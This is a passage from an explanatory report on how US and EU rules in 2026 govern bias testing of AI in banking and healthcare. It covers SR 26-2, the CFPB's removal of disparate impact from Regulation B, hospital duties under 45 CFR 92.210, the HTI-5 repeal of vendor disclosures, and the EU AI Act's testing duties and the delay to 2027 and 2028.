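For 15 years, SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on banks' models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, developed it together in 2011. ContrarianAI's *OCC Bulletin 2011-12* quotes the OCC's version, under which banks should review each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted". The review had to determine whether the model was working as intended and whether the bank's existing checks on it were enough.

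The review was less demanding than validating every model from scratch each year. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require annual validation. The review was not necessarily a bias test either, since a bank could confirm that a credit model predicted defaults accurately without comparing groups.

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the frequency of validation depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, the limits of the data and other practical constraints. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, then monitor, as often as they choose, whether changes in products, clients or markets have affected it.

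A bank that retrains its credit model every month may now test it more than once a year, while one that has used the same formula for three years may test it less often. The second bank is more worrying because, in the study of veterans' hospitals, the gap in accuracy between women and men grew in models that nobody had changed. A yearly minimum at least requires someone to check unchanged models.

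The new guidance has other weaknesses. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe banking. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", so discrimination seems to matter under it mainly when it could cost the bank money.

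According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency at the same time withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, including an appendix on legal compliance.

### Rules that still apply to a bank's language model

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks that use language models therefore have no federal model-risk guidance written for those models, although the agencies say each bank's own risk management should determine which controls to use.

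Other rules depend on what the bank does with the model. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, published in December 2026, gives the example of a vendor's assistant that helps staff sort credit applications. The bank might record it as outside the model-risk guidance, but the assistant still influences who gets a loan, so the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Act, requires the bank to give rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the denial, however complex the model is. The 2023 guidance on vendors also applies.

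Regulatory Council suggests sampling denials in which AI played a part and checking whether the bank can reconstruct the real reason for each one. This would usefully supplement a paired test of decisions, which can miss unequal reasons of the kind Agarwal and colleagues found.

The guidance can also affect the use of language models indirectly. If a language model reads payslips and passes the applicant's income to a conventional scoring model, SR 26-2 still covers the scoring model. That model's risk depends partly on the quality of its inputs, so a bank validating it has good reason to check the language model's figures.

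American Banker's June opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) likewise argued that the exclusion does not free banks from managing these tools. It also said that validating them before launch is "nearly impossible", because vendors keep updating them and staff find new uses for them. That is too pessimistic about bias testing, because a lender can run paired applications through the exact system it plans to launch. The lender cannot know how long the result will hold, so it has reason to repeat the test after launch.

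### The promised request for information

In April 2026 the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, "in the near future". Such a request invites comments and often comes before new guidance. The agencies did not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cited a Reuters report that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so these materials could reach more institutions than anything the OCC does.

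On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title uses the government's new term for AI, which comes from a recent executive order. The framework covers credit decisions and is aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI, which SR 26-2 leaves out. However, it creates no duties. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported that banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves.

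The framework is still the best indication of what an OCC examiner may ask. Examiners look at the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given the system, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example (2026), a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that a bank may assess each use before launch and again after a material change. The frequency of checks may depend on how quickly the system changes, how much its answers vary, and whether it relies on a model that an outside company continuously updates. Monitoring may cover rare but serious failures as well as average performance. These provisions resemble a schedule of tests triggered by events,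 but they use "may" throughout rather than "must".

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework on 23 November. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objected that banks could reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason and decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. A week earlier it had called for independent audits of lending models.

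The framework does acknowledge part of this problem. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations but can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a violation. The criticism is stronger on what banks must do about this, because an examiner cannot use the framework to require a bank to compare how it treats different groups.

### The end of disparate impact in Regulation B

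The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule on 22 April 2026 that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which had included it since 1977 as the "effects test". The rule took effect on 21 July.

Suppose a lender's system rejects everyone who has moved house three times in two years, and this excludes far more Black applicants than white ones. Under the old regulation, the lender could be liable even if it did not intend to discriminate, unless it showed that the rule met a legitimate business need which it could not reasonably meet in a less discriminatory way. The new regulation states that the Act does not provide for this "effects test".

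Treating applicants differently because of race is still illegal. It is also illegal to use a neutral factor as a proxy if the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage a group. The house-moving rule would break the regulation if the lender chose it to keep out Black applicants, but not if the lender chose it only to reduce defaults.

The rule also made two changes that matter less for testing. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the rule narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, so the ban no longer covers practices such as where a bank advertises or opens branches. The rule also barred for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes.

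The CFPB based the change mainly on the wording of the Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other traits. The bureau concluded that this wording does not cover neutral practices. It accepted that lenders and borrowers might have relied on the old interpretation, but thought matching the regulation to the Act was more important. The change also followed the president's April 2025 order against disparate-impact enforcement.

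The National Consumer Law Center replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that regulators and courts had accepted disparate impact for about 50 years. Congress amended the Act several times in that period without objecting. According to a Senate report from the 1970s, Congress wanted the approach of *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case in which the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact.

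The CFPB's strongest argument is the wording of the credit statute. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, partly because its text refers to the consequences of an action and not only to the motive. The employment and housing statutes both contain phrases of that kind, such as "otherwise adversely affect" and "otherwise make unavailable", but the credit statute does not. The bureau's critics have their strongest support in the legislative history and the long record of consistent interpretation. A court that reads statutes mainly by their words would probably side with the bureau.

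The National Fair Housing Alliance sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington, DC, in May 2026, asking the court to cancel the rule. The alliance argues that the rule contradicts the Act, that the bureau's acting director had no authority to issue it, and that the process was inadequate. The public submitted more than 60,000 comments in the 32 days allowed, but the final rule was largely unchanged from the proposal. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and the case was still pending shortly before the rule took effect.

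Even if the rule survives, federal courts could read the Act differently, because since a 2024 Supreme Court decision they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A borrower could still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Act, but would have to persuade the court that the CFPB's reading is wrong.

### Why lenders still have reason to test

The legal risk now depends heavily on the type of loan:

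| Loan | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage or home equity loan | Illegal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act | Fair Housing Act, and some state laws |
| Credit card, car, personal or business loan | Illegal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Some state laws, or the federal Act if a court rejects the CFPB's reading |

In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed repealing its regulation on disparate-impact claims. Repeal would remove the government's instructions for handling these claims, but it could not overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. Mortgage lenders therefore still have a reason under federal law to compare approval rates and interest rates between groups, but this reason does not extend to older applicants because the Fair Housing Act does not cover age.

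For other loans, NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has written to remind lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be illegal under state law. Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects to its fair-housing law in May 2026. A bank that lends nationwide with one system would have to test that system or use a separate one in these states.

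Paired tests are still legally relevant. If a system quotes a higher rate when only the applicant's race changes, that looks like disparate treatment, which is illegal for every kind of loan. A lender that saw this result and kept using the system would find it much harder to argue that it never intended the difference.

Borrowers generally have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a borrower could sue as late as 2031 over a loan made in 2026, and the regulation may have changed again by then. A lender that stopped testing in 2026 would have no test results from that time for the system it was using.

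Cooley reports that the OCC has removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations. Federal supervisors are therefore less likely to be the first to find a problem, and a private lawsuit or a state investigation is probably the greater risk for now.

### Hospitals' duty to identify and reduce discrimination

The US rule for healthcare is more direct, because it specifically addresses the tools that support medical decisions. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban on discrimination in Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI as well as paper flowcharts and formulas. Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had two duties:

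1. **Identify.** They must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
2. **Mitigate.** For each such tool, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that using it leads to discrimination.

The first duty is explicitly ongoing, so a hospital cannot meet it by making a list once. But the regulation does not set an interval or require a statistical test. What counts as reasonable depends on the hospital. When the health department issued the regulation, it said it would consider factors such as the hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended, and what the developer had told the hospital about possible discrimination. A large university hospital would probably have to do more than a rural clinic with the same software.

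A hospital carrying out its duty to identify tools by searching for those with race as an input would have missed the cost-prediction model studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, because that model did not use race. The regulation's general ban on discrimination would still have applied, but the hospital would have had no specific duty to check the model. A language model that takes a whole chart as input is easier to identify, because the chart nearly always includes the patient's age and sex.

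It is less clear whether the regulation covers software that only drafts notes. A summary that omits a symptom can affect the next doctor's decision, which is a good argument for including such software. A cautious hospital would put software that summarizes charts on its list.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that treated discrimination based on gender identity as sex discrimination. The health department issued a notice of partial vacatur (cancellation by a court) in June 2026. As of December 2026, the duties in section 92.210 still apply to the six listed traits but no longer cover gender identity.

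Some of the largest gaps found in medical studies, including the dizziness study by Tessler and colleagues, involved transgender patients. This federal regulation no longer requires hospitals to look for such gaps, though they can still test for them and have good medical reasons to.

### The 31 disclosures and their removal

A hospital that buys a tool often knows little about how the developer built or tested it. ONC tried to address this with its HTI-1 rule, issued in early 2024. From January 2025, makers of certified health-record software had to give users 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supplied. The definition of a predictive tool was broad enough to include a language model that recommended a diagnosis or treatment.

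The items covered the tool's purpose, the uses its developer warned against, the patients in the training data, the use of race or sex as an input, and measures of accuracy and fairness. Six of the 31 concerned what happened after launch:

- how, and how often, the developer monitored the tool's accuracy over time
- how accurate the tool was on local data
- how, and how often, the developer monitored its fairness over time
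- how fair it was on local data
- how, and how often, the developer updated it
- how often the developer corrected problems with accuracy or fairness

The rule required disclosure but did not require annual fairness tests. It still let hospitals compare products. A buyer could see, for example, that one vendor checked fairness quarterly and another had not checked since launch.

The HTI-5 rule of October 2026 removes the 31 disclosures. ONC proposed this in December 2025 as part of a wider effort to reduce the cost of certifying software. The case for removal is that a long form costs money to maintain and helps nobody if busy clinicians do not read it. But the staff who choose and test a hospital's software also read the disclosures and need the information, and section 92.210 still requires the hospital to make reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination.

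Hospitals can ask for the same items in a purchase contract. A large hospital group can probably insist on them, while a small hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

### The Joint Commission and CHAI

Professional standards could fill some of this gap. The Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) brings together health systems, technology companies and researchers. In September 2025 the two organizations published guidance on using AI responsibly. It was meant as the basis for more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification, which arrived in 2026.

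Under the guidance, hospitals should assess the risk of bias, monitor tools after launch and report safety problems. The amount of monitoring should depend on the risk, with more for tools that are closer to decisions about patients. The guidance does not set a fixed interval between tests, so one hospital could check a triage tool every quarter and another could check the same tool once a year, and both could reasonably say they were following it.

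This flexibility is defensible. A tool that suggests appointment times does not need the same testing schedule as one that decides who sees a doctor first, and a small hospital may need more than a year to collect enough cases to compare groups. But a better standard would require each hospital to write down how often it will test each tool, which changes would trigger an earlier test, and its reasons for both.

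### How many hospitals test for bias

The figures on hospital practice seem to show rapid progress. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 national survey. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy with data from their own health system, but only 44% had tested them for bias with that data. In ONC's figures for 2024, 74% of hospitals that used predictive models reported evaluating them for bias.

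The two figures are not directly comparable:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that reported testing for bias | 44% | 74% |
| What the figure counts | Tests with the hospital's own data | Evaluation for bias of at least some models |
| Hospitals that had tested most or all of their models | Not reported | 57% |

A hospital that had relied on a vendor's national test should not have been counted in 2023. In 2024, a hospital with ten models could be counted after evaluating only a few of them. Some of the 30-point increase may be real, but the change in how hospitals were counted could explain much of it.

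The 57% figure means that 43% of the hospitals using predictive models had not checked most of them for bias, or did not know whether they had. The surveys do not show how recent the tests were or what they measured.

In the 2023 survey, hospitals were more likely to test with local data if they belonged to a larger system, had higher operating margins or developed their own models. The hospitals least likely to test may therefore be those with the fewest resources to cope with a faulty tool.

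Neither figure measures how many hospitals test their language models. The nearest evidence comes from Everson and colleagues, who found that some hospitals added a language model without having checked most of their predictive models. Nobody has published a national figure for how many hospitals have checked whether AI-drafted notes differ by patients' race or sex.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

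The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies one set of duties to lending, hiring and healthcare. It classifies some uses as high-risk, including screening job applicants, assessing the creditworthiness of individuals and prioritising emergency patients. AI that is part of a medical device is also high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside body. Loans to companies are not classified as high-risk, and software that only drafts notes may also fall outside the category.

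Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The employer, bank or hospital that uses the system is the *deployer*.

| Duty | Who has it | What it implies for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Data (Article 10) | Provider | Examine the training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent them |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Test before sale, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and review the risks regularly throughout the system's life |
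| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, following a written plan |
| Monitoring in use (Article 26) | Deployer | Watch how the system works, and stop using it and tell the provider if it may be causing harm |

A single test before launch would not satisfy these duties. The Act describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process", and a provider would struggle to show that it was monitoring compliance if it never looked at results for different groups. But the Act does not specify how often to test or which measure of bias to use, so the provider chooses both and must be able to defend its choices to a regulator.

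A company that builds a hiring tool on another company's language model will find the duty on data especially hard to meet. It cannot inspect most of the text that trained the model, so in practice it can examine only its own fine-tuning and test data. This makes testing the finished tool more important.

The Act also requires a provider to repeat its compliance assessment after a "substantial modification" to the system. This is either a change in the system's purpose or a change that affects compliance and that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment. Replacing the underlying language model could easily qualify. A provider might avoid repeating the assessment by describing such replacements in advance, together with the tests it would run each time. This would benefit applicants because it would commit the provider to testing every new model.

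For hiring and credit systems, the provider usually carries out this assessment itself. New York's audit covers much less, but an independent auditor must do it.

Monitoring requires cooperation between the provider, which knows how the system works, and the deployer (the employer or bank), which has the applications and decisions. Deployers must keep the system's automatic records for at least six months. If a provider tests once a year and the deployer keeps records only for the minimum period, half of the year's decisions will be missing from the test. A sensible contract would set a longer period, within the limits of privacy law. As an exception, banks can meet their monitoring duty as deployers by following existing rules on how banks manage themselves.

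### The delay to 2027 and 2028

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and emergency triage, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

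Companies are right that they cannot easily build a testing programme around standards that do not exist. But the companies that sell these systems could already have been running paired tests and group comparisons, which do not depend on those standards.

In the meantime, older EU laws forbid both direct discrimination and indirect discrimination, the European equivalent of disparate impact. In employment, they cover race, sex, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. In services such as credit, they cover race and sex, and some member states go further. A rejected applicant can already sue, but discrimination is hard to prove when only the company can see the system's results.

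The delay may last longer for high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, because the Act generally exempts them until their design changes significantly. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could avoid the duties as long as it doesn't significantly change the tool's design. But few tools built on language models are likely to stay unchanged for long, because providers withdraw the models so quickly.

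### Using sensitive data to find bias

EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to process data about race, health, religion or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. An employer may therefore lack the ethnicity data needed to compare groups, a problem that US mortgage lenders do not have. The restriction usually covers disability too, because it counts as health data. It does not cover sex or age, so testing for bias by either is legally simpler.

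The original AI Act included an exception that let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to test for bias. The 2026 amendment extends it to deployers and to other AI systems. A bank could therefore run these tests on a system it had bought, instead of depending on the vendor.

The use of sensitive data must still be strictly necessary, which means that the organisation could not find or correct the bias with other data, such as artificial or anonymised records. The organisation must limit who can see the sensitive data, keep them from other organisations, and record why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

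The deletion rule makes repeated testing harder. Suppose a bank asks 5,000 applicants for their ethnicity, finds a gap in approvals, corrects it and deletes the answers. To test again a year later, it has to ask a new group of applicants. It can still compare the two years if it keeps the totals for each group, such as 400 approvals out of 1,000 applications, which are too large to identify anybody. It should decide which totals to keep before deleting the individual records, because it cannot check a different cut-off or combination of traits afterwards.

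The exception lets organisations use sensitive data but does not oblige applicants to provide it. Many may decline to tell a prospective employer their ethnicity or whether they have a disability. Paired tests need no such data, so they will probably remain the easier method for European employers and banks.
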